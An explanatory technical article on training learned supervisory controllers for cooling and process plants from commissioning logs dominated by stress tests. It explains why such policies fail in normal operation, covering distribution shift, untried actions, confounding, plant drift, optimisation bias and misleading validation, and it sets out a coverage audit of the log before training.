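# Training plant controllers on commissioning data dominated by stress tests, and checking them for normal operation

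## What commissioning data contains and how a controller is trained on it

Commissioning is the period before handover when engineers test and tune a new plant and show that it meets its specification. Meanwhile, the plant's control computers record temperatures, flows, pressures, valve positions and power draw at regular intervals. A program can learn from this log how to run the plant, and can then take over decisions from operators or fixed rules.

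Much of the commissioning log may come from stress tests, which deliberately push the plant to or near a limit, for example by throttling flow or forcing full load. Normal operation, meaning the loads, weather and equipment states the plant runs in for most of its life after handover, is quite different, so a controller trained mostly on stress tests may choose badly there. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which a controller was trained mainly on stress-test data and then measured running a plant in normal operation. The evidence has to come from related cases, mostly cooling plants, with some process plants, water treatment works and power grids.

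A cooling plant is also the easiest example to follow. Large refrigeration machines called chillers cool the water, and pumps send it through a building or data hall, where it picks up heat. In a water-cooled plant, a second circuit, the condenser water, carries the heat from the chillers to cooling towers, which release it into the outside air.

### The tests and their traces in the log

Commissioning starts with single parts and ends with the whole plant. *Commissioning & Performance Validation*, from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, divides data centre commissioning into five levels. Level 1 is a test at the factory, and level 2 is a check of delivery and installation. At level 3, engineers confirm that components are ready to run. At level 4, they test each system's full performance under various conditions, and at level 5 they run all the systems together,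 including during failures. Most of the data a controller can learn from comes from the last two levels, because little of the plant runs before then.

The basic unit of commissioning is the functional performance test, in which engineers check that components work together as the owner requires. In its commissioning guide, the US General Services Administration (GSA, 2020), which manages federal buildings, asks for written step-by-step test instructions, including how to configure the system beforehand and return it to normal afterwards. The test record must give the date and time, the ambient conditions and load, the expected and observed performance, and whether the test was a first attempt or a repeat. This record is as valuable as the log to anyone who later trains a controller, because it is the surest way to tell which rows of the log came from a test.

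GSA also wants tests run under steady conditions. This makes sense for acceptance, but it fills the log with nearly identical rows. Four hours at one load, logged every five minutes, produces 48 of them.

Abrupt jumps separate the flat stretches. According to the Engineered Systems trade column *How to spot performance problems hidden beneath the surface?*, testers save time by drastically overriding setpoints (the target values that control loops try to hold) or even sensor readings to trigger the required reaction. They then mark each step as pass or fail. Depending on how the automation system stores overrides, the log of a January test may therefore contain a summer temperature that a tester typed in, and a program learning from that log cannot detect that the air was cold.

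The column also describes a fault in a large air handler. The hot-water and chilled-water valves hunted all day, and the discharge air swung between 55 and 75 °F (13 and 24 °C) around a setpoint of 65 °F (18 °C). Field testing could easily have missed the fault because the rooms stayed comfortable and the valves opened and closed as needed. A log of normal operation revealed it, along with a waste of more than $40,000 a year.

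Step tests are gentler. An engineer moves one valve, pump speed or setpoint by a fixed amount, holds everything else as steady as possible and records the response, usually to tune a control loop. The log shows the effect of that one change, which is what a learning program needs. But a step test is short, and its data describe the plant only around the load and weather at the time.

Testing a chiller's capacity requires heat for it to remove, but a new building has few people or machines to supply that heat. For a centrifugal chiller, UFGS's *Functional Performance Test Checklist*, part of the US government's guide specifications, has the contractor start an air handler to provide load. In data centres, engineers bring in load banks, which are electric heaters that stand in for the computers. The fans inside real servers drive air through the racks, and Mission Critical's *Row-level testing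 method* warns that load banks distort this air flow even when a small one stands outside every rack. Heaters mounted inside the racks reproduce it more closely. A log from a load-bank test may therefore combine a realistic amount of heat with air temperatures that will never occur in the finished hall.

Once the heat is in place, the stress tests begin. In a throttling test, engineers partly close valves or slow the pumps to find out how little flow the chillers tolerate, or to prove that an alarm works. The log then records high load with low flow, a combination that any well-designed controller avoids. In a failure test, they trip a pump, a chiller or a power feed and watch whether the standby equipment takes over. These events are brief, and if the plant recovers within four minutes, a log sampled every five minutes may show only the states before and after.

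Integrated tests combine all of this. Aggreko's *Loadbank and Commissioning for Data Centres* (2020), a paper from a supplier with an interest in load-bank testing, describes them as tests at full load, with varying loads and staged machinery failures. The amount of stress testing in a log depends a good deal on the type of building. *Beyond Traditional*, from the facility managers' journal FMJ, contrasts data centres, where teams run scripted normal and failure scenarios, with ordinary commercial buildings, whose commissioning may not require such thorough failure testing.

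The rest of the log is not a fair sample of normal operation either. Engineered Systems' *Commissioning* column points out that trends recorded before handover cover a single season and an almost empty building. ACHR News' *Pumps and Flow Controls in Large Chilled Water System Startup* gives a worked example in which the load on the first day is 30% of design. Weather narrows the sample further. GSA notes that chillers and cooling towers can be hard to test in winter, and advises owners to plan a return visit in a better season. A controller that goes live before that visit has not been trained on the data collected then.

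GSA expects some systems to fail at first and need retesting after repair, so part of the commissioning log describes a plant with faults that no longer exist. ASHRAE observes that the instrumentation and control systems are often the last to complete commissioning. When they are, data from the early tests may be incomplete or missing.

### Loops, setpoints and interlocks

Plant control has layers, and a learned controller normally works in only one of them. The lowest layer consists of loops that each hold one measurement at its setpoint. In the ACHR News example, the chilled-water pumps speed up or slow down to hold a set pressure difference at the main pipes. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) reports that PID controllers dominate this layer. A PID controller computes its correction from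 the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

Supervisory control sits above the loops, choosing the setpoints and deciding which machines run. For example, it decides how cold the chilled water should be on a given afternoon, and whether to run two chillers at part load or one near its limit, depending on which uses less power. Savings come largely from such choices, and learned controllers are usually used at this level.

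*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement on real equipment, in a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt. A learned controller directs two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. Each has three options; the boiler, for example, can be off or on at one of two setpoints. Every three minutes, the controller picks one of the 81 possible combinations. The programmable logic controller, the industrial computer that runs the local loops, still sequences the pumps and valves and regulates temperatures.

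Interlocks are separate from both layers. An interlock is a protective rule, in hardware or in the local controller, that blocks or stops equipment regardless of what the layers above request. No policy may override an interlock, however good the policy's record. The UFGS checklist includes a simple example, the proof-of-flow switch. The chiller must not run unless this switch detects water moving through it, because still water could freeze inside the chiller.

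The lower layers also affect how to interpret the log. An interlock may hold a chiller off when the supervisor commands it to start, so the log needs the equipment's actual status as well as the command. Otherwise, the program learns that starting a chiller does nothing. Loop tuning has a subtler effect, because the plant's response to a new setpoint depends partly on the loops beneath the supervisor. If technicians retune a loop in the third week, the plant will respond differently from how it did in the first two weeks of data.

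### The vocabulary of learned control

The *state* is the set of measurements and outside conditions that matter for the next decision. In a cooling plant it includes the heat load, the outdoor temperature and humidity, the water temperatures and which machines are running. Sensors rarely measure all of it. Lademann and colleagues could not determine exactly how much heat their storage tanks held, because the water forms layers and each tank had only three thermometers.

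An *action* is what the controller sets, such as a chilled-water setpoint of 8 °C with two chillers on. The *policy* is the rule that turns plant measurements into actions, and here it is learned from data. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses "policy" and "feedback controller" interchangeably. In that sense, a handwritten rule such as "start a second chiller above 80% load" is also a policy.

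The *reward* is a number that scores each step. For a cooling plant, it might be the negative of the electricity cost, minus a penalty whenever the supply water is too warm. Plant logs don't include the reward, so engineers choose a formula and calculate it afterwards. Deciding how much weight to give each term takes judgement, since comfort and wear have no obvious price. The Darmstadt controller's reward combined energy and maintenance costs with penalties for temperature errors, frequent starts and short running times.

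A *dynamics model* predicts the plant's next state from its present state and the action taken. Bloor and colleagues illustrate the idea with a toy reactor: at medium temperature, high coolant flow moves it to low temperature with a probability of 90% and leaves it where it is with a probability of 10%. In symbols the model is p(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given state s and action a. If r is the reward and π the policy, the aim of learning is to find the π that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

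maximise over π: E[ r(s₀, a₀, s₁) + r(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … ], with each action aₜ chosen by π from the state sₜ.

(Bloor and colleagues minimise a cost instead, which comes to the same thing with the sign reversed.)

Each pair of neighbouring rows in the log supplies one example of a state, an action and the state that followed. The *logging controller* is whatever chose those actions, such as a test engineer, a fixed rule or an automatic loop. During commissioning it can change several times a day. NIST, the US standards institute, field-tested commissioning software that has one mode for monitoring a building in normal operation and another for commanding equipment into its various operating modes and recording the response. If a log mixes data from the two without labels, it is impossible to tell from the log which one an action came from or why it was taken, for example whether a pump was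 slowed to save energy or to trigger an alarm.

There are two main ways to build a controller from such a log. The first is *offline reinforcement learning*. *Reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from rewards, usually by trying actions and observing what follows. The offline version learns only from recorded data, without trying actions on the plant. For a cooling plant, that means searching three weeks of rows for setpoints that led to low power use and cold enough water, and building a policy from them. The second way is to fit a dynamics model to the log and use it for *model predictive control*, which compares possible sequences of actions, such as chiller schedules for the next four hours, applies the first step of the best sequence, and repeats the calculation when new measurements arrive. Both methods rely on the same log, which contains no data on how the plant responds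 to setpoints that nobody tried.

### Why anyone trains on this data

At handover, commissioning data is the only record of a new plant's behaviour. ASHRAE already recommends storing the trends from levels 4 and 5 as a baseline, so that operators can later check that the plant performs as designed. Training a controller is a considerably more demanding use of the same data, but the data is already available, and the alternatives are expensive or slow.

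One alternative is to train the controller in a simulator, as Lademann and colleagues did. They describe building and validating a detailed model as a substantial effort, partly because manufacturers often do not disclose how their local controllers work. Even after calibration, the simulator's totals over two days differed from the measured ones by 6% for electrical energy and 5% for gas. Several calibrated parameters were also at the edge of their permitted range, a sign that something in the model or the measurements was wrong. Trial and error on the live plant is worse, because reinforcement learning without a model needs a lot of data and many of its early attempts would be poor.

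Data from a sister plant can help where one exists. ASHRAE reports that developers of AI data centres now often repeat a prototype many times, though the next building may follow the last by only a few months, so the older plant may not have a full year of data either. The remaining choice is to wait for a year of normal operation, which would bring every season into the log but leave the owner without the controller's expected savings for that year. Owners under pressure to open early are unlikely to welcome that, which makes it tempting to start with the commissioning log.

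### An illustrative plant

All the worked examples use one imaginary plant. Its numbers are invented to make the problem clear and are not estimates of what real logs contain.

The plant is water-cooled. Its log has one entry every five minutes for 21 winter days, or 6,048 rows in total.

| Part of the log | Rows | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress tests | 4,536 | 378 | 75% |
| Idle | 756 | 63 | 12.5% |
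| Ordinary automatic running | 756 | 63 | 12.5% |
| Total | 6,048 | 504 | 100% |

The stress tests ran at 85–100% of design load with throttled pumps. After handover, the plant will spend most of its time at 35–65% load, through all seasons, with its pumps free to deliver the flow the control loops require. Cold air during the tests let the towers return cool condenser water, which makes a chiller's work easier. The log therefore pairs near-full load with easy conditions, and it has no rows from warm days. Only the 63 hours of automatic running resemble normal operation, and those hours also fall in winter. They fill 756 rows, about 0.7% of the 105,120 that a year of normal operation would fill at the same logging interval.

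## How a policy learned from stress tests fails in normal operation

Suppose the owner of the illustrative plant trains a controller on the 21-day log and lets it run the plant from spring onwards. The controller can choose badly for several separate reasons, and operators need to tell them apart because the remedies differ. For example, an extra month of data from warm days does little to correct a model that predicts the opposite of the pumps' real effect.

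### Loads and weather missing from the log

The simplest failure occurs when the policy meets conditions that are missing from the log. This is one form of *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions and actions in the training data and those in use. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials in which a learned controller ran the chiller plants of a university and a mixed-use commercial building. In mild weather, running two chillers used more energy than running one at a load of about 200 tons of refrigeration (700 kW), but less at 800 tons (2,800 kW). A policy trained on a log recorded only near 800 tons could learn to run two chillers at every load, which would waste energy at 200 tons.

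The weather can also change the plant's operating mode. Some chiller plants have a free-cooling mode, in which cold weather cools the water while the compressors stay off. Luo and colleagues point out that the available actions and the limits differ between this mode and normal compressor cooling. A winter log may hold plenty of data on one mode and very little on the other.

The gaps in the data also tend to fall where a controller could save the most. In one of the two trials, the savings over the conventional controller were larger at low load and in cool weather than at high load and in warm weather. Luo and colleagues suggest that equipment running near its capacity leaves the controller fewer choices. If so, stress tests provide data mainly from the conditions where a controller can save the least.

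Operators can recognise this failure by plotting the prediction error against load and outdoor temperature. In the example plant, the error would stay small on cold days near full load and grow at part load or in warm weather.

### Actions nobody tried

A policy can also fail at a familiar load and in familiar weather if it chooses an action that the log does not contain. The illustrative log contains only throttled flow near full load, and only the flows that the automatic loops commanded at part load.

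A heat balance shows how badly a model can guess in such a gap. In the form that LBNL, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, gives with a chiller-plant data set, the heat load equals the water's flow rate times its density, its specific heat and the difference between its entering and leaving temperatures. With the flow m in kilograms per second, the density drops out, and the temperature rise for a load Q is

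ΔT = Q / (m × c), where c = 4.19 kJ/(kg·K) for water.

Say the engineers held the load at 1,000 kW and throttled the flow to 12 kg/s in one test and 24 kg/s in another. A model that draws a straight line through the two results gives these predictions:

| Flow | Temperature rise from the heat balance | Straight line through the two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 12 kg/s (tested) | 19.9 K | 19.9 K |
| 18 kg/s | 13.3 K | 14.9 K |
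| 24 kg/s (tested) | 9.9 K | 9.9 K |
| 40 kg/s | 6.0 K | −3.3 K |

Between the tested flow rates, the line's error is less than 2 K. At 40 kg/s the error is more than 9 K, and the line predicts that water returns colder than it left after absorbing 1,000 kW of heat, which is physically impossible. Few learned models are straight lines, but a very common type of neural network is built from piecewise-linear units, so its predictions also follow straight lines far enough outside its data.

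Offline reinforcement learning has its own version of the problem. Many of its methods learn a function Q(s, a) (unrelated to the heat load above), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. They train it towards the target

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where r is again the reward, s′ the next state and γ a factor, usually just below 1, that gives later rewards less weight. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, explain why this causes trouble with recorded data. The maximum runs over all possible actions, including those that nobody recorded, for which the estimate is a guess. If one guess is far too high, the maximum picks it out and the training target inherits the error. Repeated updates then pass it back to earlier states, and the policy ends up pursuing rewards that do not exist.

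In the plant, a policy learned from stress tests favours settings at or beyond the edge of the recorded range, and the savings it predicts do not appear on the electricity meter.

### Cause confused with circumstance

The test engineers throttled the pumps only when the load was high. Low flow and high power therefore occur together in the log, although the load caused most of the power use. A learning program cannot separate the effect of flow on power from the effect of load unless the log also contains different flows at the same load.

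Two invented readings are enough to show the difficulty. With a load of 1,000 kW and a flow of 24 kg/s, the plant draws 200 kW of electricity. With a load of 500 kW and a flow of 40 kg/s, it draws 100 kW. Both of these models fit the readings exactly:

- power = 0.2 × load
- power = 350 − 6.25 × flow

If the flow rises to 48 kg/s while the load stays at 500 kW, the load model predicts no change from 100 kW, whereas the flow model predicts a drop to 50 kW. A policy based on the flow model would run the pumps hard all summer and increase the electricity bill. More rows of the same kind would not help distinguish the models, because both would fit those rows too.

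Engineers can rule out some of these mistakes in advance. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) constrains its model so that more coolant flow or more heat can never reduce the predicted cooling power. Without this constraint, according to the paper, the model could learn spurious correlations and make unsafe recommendations. The flow model above would violate the constraint. But the constraint fixes only the direction of an effect, and a model that satisfies it can still get the size badly wrong.

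The obvious sign of this failure is that the plant responds in the wrong direction, or hardly at all, when operators change one control and hold the rest steady. This can happen even on a cold day near full load, conditions for which the log has thousands of rows.

### A plant that changes after handover

A commissioning log describes a plant when it is new, but the plant later changes. Luo and colleagues list several changes in theirs. Scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion build up on heat exchangers and reduce a chiller's capacity and efficiency over months to years, until a cleaning abruptly restores the efficiency. Temperature sensors drift, and recalibrating the chiller sensors during the work made their readings jump. Engineers also changed the code that turned the controller's outputs into equipment commands several times during the trials, and retuning a loop has a similar effect.

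Engineers can tell these changes from the other failures by the timing of the error. The error grows even in conditions that the log covers well. Fouling or drift increases it slowly, while a recalibration or a software update increases it overnight. When the error jumps, comparing the date with the maintenance record will often identify the cause. Even perfect commissioning tests could not have prevented the error, because the data were correct when the engineers recorded them.

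The problem extends beyond one pair of sites. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), cites field observations that learned cooling control gets worse under changing conditions, and lists sensitivity to changed scenarios as an unresolved problem.

### States that the policy creates

A controller's mistakes change the plant and can move it to states where the controller's model is even less accurate. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a helicopter. A program fits a model to data recorded near an expert's flight path. The policy derived from the model strays slightly from that path into a region where the model predicts poorly, and control deteriorates.

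In a cooling plant, this might begin with the policy choosing a chilled-water setpoint that is two degrees too high. The rooms warm up, the air handlers open their valves, the flow rises and the return water gets warmer. The commissioning data doesn't include that combination at that load, so the policy's next choice is based on weaker evidence than its choice of setpoint was.

In power grids, some learned controllers for solar inverters set their output according to the local voltage, which their own output affects. Dobbe, Sondermeijer and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Distributed Energy Services*, warn that this feedback easily becomes unstable, for instance when an operator adjusts the substation voltage so that it no longer matches the training data, or when neighbouring controllers react to one another. Their own design uses only inputs that the controllers cannot influence, such as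 the local load. This removes the feedback but leaves the controllers unable to detect a fault or an operator's intervention. A supervisor in a cooling plant could likewise rely mainly on load and weather, but letting it ignore the water temperature altogether would be rash.

In normal operation, the policy typically starts well and gets worse over hours or days, and its setpoints may swing back and forth. Predictions improve again soon after the conventional controller takes over.

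### How optimisation and long predictions enlarge the errors

The model is wrong in places, and these errors do more harm when a policy searches for the best action, because the search favours actions whose results the model overestimates.

Take 20 candidate settings that would all draw exactly 100 kW. Let the model's errors be independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 5 kW. The lowest of the 20 predictions will then average about 91 kW. The model has no overall bias, yet the setting that wins the comparison looks 9% better than it is. A larger search increases the effect, and the controller of Luo and colleagues generated 100,000 candidates at each decision. (Errors for similar settings are usually similar, so the real effect is smaller than a calculation with 100,000 independent errors would suggest.)

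Errors also vary more where data are scarce, so the predictions that most overstate performance are likely to come from there. Ross and Bagnell note that a model can seriously underestimate the cost of entering rarely explored regions, which pushes the policy toward them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this *model exploitation* and notes that more planning inside a flawed model can increase it.

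In *Very Exciting*, Raisch, Koch and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on routine heating data from simulated houses and used it for model predictive control. The network's average error in predicting indoor temperature an hour ahead was 0.07 K on further routine data, but rose to 3.6 K once the optimiser was choosing the heating. The heating term in the controller's objective was about half that of the best controller in the study, but its discomfort penalty was 80,915, compared with 30 for the best controller. The optimiser probably found heating plans for which the network wrongly predicted comfortable rooms.

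Planning several steps ahead adds another source of error. To look more than one step ahead, the program feeds each prediction back into the dynamics model as the next starting point, along with its error. Let ε be the largest error in one step, and let L be the factor by which a gap between two states can grow from one step to the next. After n steps, the error is at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = ε × (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1), for L other than 1.

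With five-minute steps and ε = 0.1 °C, an hour's prediction takes 12 steps. If L is 1.1, the bound after an hour is 2.1 °C and keeps growing. If L is 0.9, the bound after an hour is 0.7 °C and never exceeds 1.0 °C.

Experiments support this distinction. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained networks on simulated systems with adjustable stability. The error soon levelled off in the stable systems but grew rapidly in those close to instability. Most temperatures in a cooling plant settle when left alone, so runaway prediction errors are less of a threat there than in a helicopter. But the experiments used random actions for both training and testing, so they measured errors under conditions similar to those in training. If ε is 2 °C because the training data included no warm afternoons, the error may still be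 too large even if it levels off.

### Why the validation score looks fine

Engineers usually check a model before handover by holding back a random part of the log, training on the rest and measuring the error on the part held back. If the log is mostly stress tests, a model can pass this check and still do badly in normal operation.

Let p(s, a) be the share of the training data with state s and action a, and q(s, a) the share of later running. If ℓ(s, a) is the model's error there, its average error in use is

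Σ q · ℓ = Σ p · (q/p) · ℓ = Σ p · w · ℓ, with w = q/p.

The error in use is therefore the training-data error with each case weighted by w. This holds exactly for any model, as long as p is above zero wherever q is. A random validation split leaves out the weights, so each case counts as often as it occurs in the log.

The illustrative plant shows how much this matters. The errors in this table are invented, and refer to predictions of the supply water temperature:

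| Regime | Mean error | Share of log (p) | Share of later running (q) | Weight (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress tests and idle | 0.3 °C | 87.5% | 5% | 0.06 |
| Normal running | 2.0 °C | 12.5% | 95% | 7.6 |

On a random validation split, the model's mean error is 0.875 × 0.3 + 0.125 × 2.0 = 0.51 °C. In use, the same model's mean error is 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 2.0 = 1.92 °C, nearly four times as large.

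Even 1.92 °C is optimistic, because the 2.0 °C error for normal running comes from 63 hours in winter. On warm days p is zero and q is not, so the ratio q/p is undefined. Reweighting cannot recover the error there because the log has no warm-day rows to reweight. If half of normal running happens in weather missing from the log, 47.5% of the weight in the sum falls on an error that can't be calculated from the log. Someone has to measure what the data covers, then fill the gaps by collecting more data or using physical knowledge.

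Ross and Bagnell use the same ratio to bound the performance of a policy that a program derives from a learned model. Slightly simplified, their result is

cost of the learned policy ≤ cost of any other policy + planning error + K × ε × (c₁ + c₂)/2.

Here ε is the model's average error on the training data, and K depends on the range of possible costs and on how heavily future costs count. The number c₁ is the largest value of w for the learned policy over all states and actions, and c₂ is the same for the comparison policy. A small training error guarantees little if c₁ is huge. If the learned policy reaches a state that the data never contained, c₁ is unbounded, and the policy can be arbitrarily worse than the controller that recorded the data. This is a worst case, but Ross and Bagnell construct examples in which the bound holds exactly. Nobody can know c₁ before the policy exists, because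 it depends on where the policy takes the plant.

### What stress tests show that routine logs cannot

The obvious response is to discard the stress tests and train on normal operation. Practitioners often do something similar. *Scalable AI-Based Chiller Optimisation System for Enhanced Energy Performance* (2024) describes a chiller optimiser in Hong Kong whose data filters removed start-ups, shut-downs and faults so that the remaining data represented normal operation. ES Magazine advises running a chiller plant on its standard control sequences for about six to ten weeks to gather training data.

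Routine data has the opposite weakness. It contains the right states but hardly any variation in the actions, because a fixed rule tends to choose the same action in the same conditions. Luo and colleagues found that models trained on such data often made no use of the actions. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a milder case from a home. One controller learned from a month of mostly constant thermostat settings, and another from a month in which the occupants had programmed lower temperatures at night. The constant settings probably made it harder to identify how the house responds to heat.

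The study of simulated houses by Raisch and colleagues is the best evidence on this point. They trained models on 64 houses and used them, without further training, to control heating in 32 others. Some models learned from routine operation and others from *excitation*, which means deliberately varying the actions so that their effects can be told apart from those of other causes.

| Training data | Error on routine data | Error while the optimiser controls the heating |
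|---|---|---|
| Routine operation | 0.03–0.08 K | 1.1–3.6 K |
| Deliberately varied heating | 0.14–0.34 K | 0.14–0.36 K |

The best model trained on varied heating had a control cost 87% lower than the best routine model, even though the routine models looked several times better when judged on routine data alone.

A good reason to keep test data is that a throttling test may be the only record of how a chiller behaves at low flow, which will matter if a pump fails two years later. Even a very long log of smooth automatic running would not contain that information.

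But the result does not carry over to stress tests in general. Raisch and colleagues varied the heating across its full range in ordinary winter weather, then tested the models in January, the same season. Commissioning engineers vary the flow mostly near full load, so the illustrative log has much of the variation that routine data lacks, but in states where the plant will seldom run. Models trained on heating that switched only between fully on and fully off gave somewhat higher average costs than those trained on heating that also passed through intermediate levels, and many commissioning tests resemble the on-off kind. The simulation also assumed perfect weather forecasts, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison on real houses.

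### Evidence from unfamiliar conditions

Learned controllers sometimes cope with conditions missing from their training. In *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, Goldfeder, Trigo and colleagues trained two controllers in a simulator of an office building, one with the standard algorithm SAC and one with DDPG, also standard. Both trained on a single 14-day period starting on 6 July. The score was the total reward over the period, which is negative here, so values nearer zero are better. On the July period, SAC scored −119.2 and DDPG −115.2, against −167.5 for the building's existing schedule. The researchers then ran both controllers, without retraining, on 14-day periods starting on 6 August, September, October and November. All the scores fell as the weather got colder, but both controllers beat the schedule in every period.

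That is encouraging for an owner whose log covers one season, with two reservations. First, the controllers learned by trying actions in the simulator, so they saw a variety of actions that no 21-day log offers. The study therefore tests almost nothing but unfamiliar weather. Second, the schedule was easy to beat. Goldfeder and colleagues averaged one controller's actions into a fixed setting for the whole week, and that setting still outperformed the schedule.

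*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a controller that its developers trained in a simulated office and then tested in four scenarios with different weather, occupancy and temperature requirements. The controller saved 5–12% of heating energy. The review also cites Wang and Hong, who found that only 11% of the reinforcement learning studies they examined had reached real buildings, and who identified limited generalisation as one of three obstacles.

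*Experimental Data-Driven Model Predictive Control of a Hospital HVAC System* (2021) describes a controller for real equipment that used a model built from 748 hours of data, about 50% more than the illustrative log. The model was checked on scenarios absent from its training data. By allowing for the larger uncertainty of the model's predictions, the controller stayed within the temperature limits when it ran. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a report by Zhan and colleagues of energy savings of 14–21% in a production data centre from offline reinforcement learning, which learns from records alone.

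None of these controllers is known to have learned mainly from commissioning data. A further search, with two queries to a preprint archive and one to the open web, found no such controller either, but a search this short could easily have missed one. The nearest case is HOFLON, the method of Durkin and colleagues, which learns from records of start-ups and changes of product grade. In two industrial case studies, a polymerisation reactor and a paper machine, it achieved a higher average reward than the best transition in the historical data. But these were the same kinds of transition it had learned from. Durkin and colleagues did not test whether it could keep the reactor running steadily after start-up, which is the task an owner would give a controller trained on stress tests.

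## Measuring how much of normal operation the data covers

An engineer can find most of the gaps in a commissioning log before anyone trains a controller on it. The tool is a coverage audit. *Coverage* is the extent to which the data contains the combinations of state and action that the policy will need, so the audit compares the log with what the plant will do after handover. It has five steps:

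1. Write down the expected normal operation, hour by hour.
2. Label every row of the log with the test it came from.
3. Count the rows in a table of load, weather and equipment state.
4. Check combinations of variables, because two variables can each lie within their recorded range although the pair never occurred.
5. Check whether the actions varied within each cell of the table.

### From the expected year to a table of cells

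The designers' load profile gives the cooling load for each hour of a typical week, and a weather file gives hourly temperature and humidity for a typical year at the site. Joining the two hour by hour pairs hot afternoons with the loads they cause. Data from a similar plant can fill in what neither file contains, such as how often a chiller is out for maintenance and how far real loads stay below the design figures. The resulting 8,760-hour forecast will be partly wrong, especially in the first year, when the site is still filling with tenants or servers. Making two or three versions with different loads shows which gaps in the data's coverage depend on the assumed load.

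The labels come mainly from the test records. Each row needs the name of its test, what chose the actions, whether an override was active, and whether the plant had a fault that technicians later repaired. A row counts as ordinary running only if the equipment was in automatic mode with no override. If a tester typed in an outdoor temperature, the weather station's reading should replace it before counting. The labels also let the engineer count tests instead of rows, since a long steady test produces many rows but shows the plant in only one condition.

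The table's bands should be divided where the plant's behaviour changes rather than at round numbers. If a second chiller starts at 70% load, a band from 60% to 80% mixes two *operating regimes*, ranges of conditions within which the plant behaves in a consistent way. Each cell holds the expected hours per year and the number of logged rows. Cells with many expected hours but few logged rows show where the data covers normal operation poorly.

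Some gaps show up only in combinations of variables. The illustrative log contains loads up to 100% and also the flows that free-running pumps deliver, so both variables look well covered, but no row has both a high load and one of those flows. Checking every combination is impractical with many variables because ten variables with five bands each make almost ten million cells. The same ten variables form only 45 pairs, and a program can fill in a 25-cell table for each pair in seconds. Tables of pairs can still miss gaps in combinations of three variables, so the engineer should also check the triples that matter physically, such as load, humidity and the number of towers running.

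Recorded ranges alone are a poor measure of coverage. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2021), in *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a range-based measure on 28 simulated data sets from robot tasks and an industrial benchmark. They multiplied the recorded ranges of all the state variables together and divided the resulting volume by the volume of all possible states. The ratio did not correlate with the amount of exploration in the data or with the performance of the policies learned from it.

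### Whether the actions varied

A cell can hold hundreds of rows and still contain no information about the effect of an action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) points out that if a fixed rule chose all the actions in the data, it is very difficult to learn a policy that outperforms the rule.

Listing the setpoints in each cell is a start, but they may vary only because the rule followed changes in load within the cell. Swazinna and colleagues therefore fit a model that predicts the logged action from the state, along with a standard deviation that measures the variation the state does not explain. If the model predicts the chilled-water setpoint to within 0.1 °C everywhere, the log contains almost no information about other setpoints. The estimated standard deviation tends to be too high in states with few rows, where it is also hardest to check.

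In *BuilDyn*, Koch, Krug and colleagues (2026) show why this step matters. For one simulated building, they counted how often each combination of indoor temperature and heating signal occurred in a year of 15-minute steps. Two ordinary controllers produced only a narrow range of combinations, while three kinds of deliberately varied heating produced far more. The researchers then trained prediction models and tested them from many starting temperatures and heating levels. The model trained under an ordinary controller predicted the right direction of temperature change in 76% of cases, compared with 96% for a model trained on heating that ramped up and down. A third model, trained on several buildings under ordinary control, was right in only 54%. The reported test covers a single winter night, although the researchers saw similar patterns at other times.

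The *condition number* detects actions that varied only in step with something else. An engineer puts the inputs of a linear model (the regressors) into a matrix, scales each column to the same spread, and divides the matrix's largest singular value by its smallest. For two inputs with correlation r, the result is

κ = √[(1 + |r|) / (1 − |r|)].

κ is 1 when the inputs are uncorrelated and infinite when they are perfectly correlated. If load and flow have a correlation of −0.98, κ is about 10, and the uncertainty in the estimated effect of flow is about five times as large as it would be with the same amount of uncorrelated data.

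A low condition number κ for the whole log can be misleading, though. Suppose the setpoint was 6 °C in the full-load tests and 9 °C at part load, with enough scatter in the load to keep the correlation moderate. The setpoint then varies across the log but never within a cell, so the engineer should calculate κ separately for each operating regime. Even then, κ applies only to a linear model. It can be low for a pump that ran either at full speed or not at all, even though the log has no data at the speeds in between.

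### Hull, distance and density ratio

Other measures ask how far an expected condition lies from the logged ones. The *convex hull* of the log is the smallest convex shape that contains every row. A point x lies inside if it is a weighted average of logged rows xᵢ:

x = Σ λᵢxᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1.

In a plot of load against flow, the hull correctly excludes high load with free flow, but it also includes regions with no data. The illustrative log has rows at 35–65% load and at 85–100%, and the hull bridges the gap between them, where a second chiller may start. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, therefore regard staying inside the hull as necessary but not sufficient. They first search the data for holes and separate clusters. If they find none, they use the hull. Otherwise they train a one-class classifier, which learns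 a boundary around the data and can follow its gaps. The boundary depends on a smoothness setting that is hard to choose automatically.

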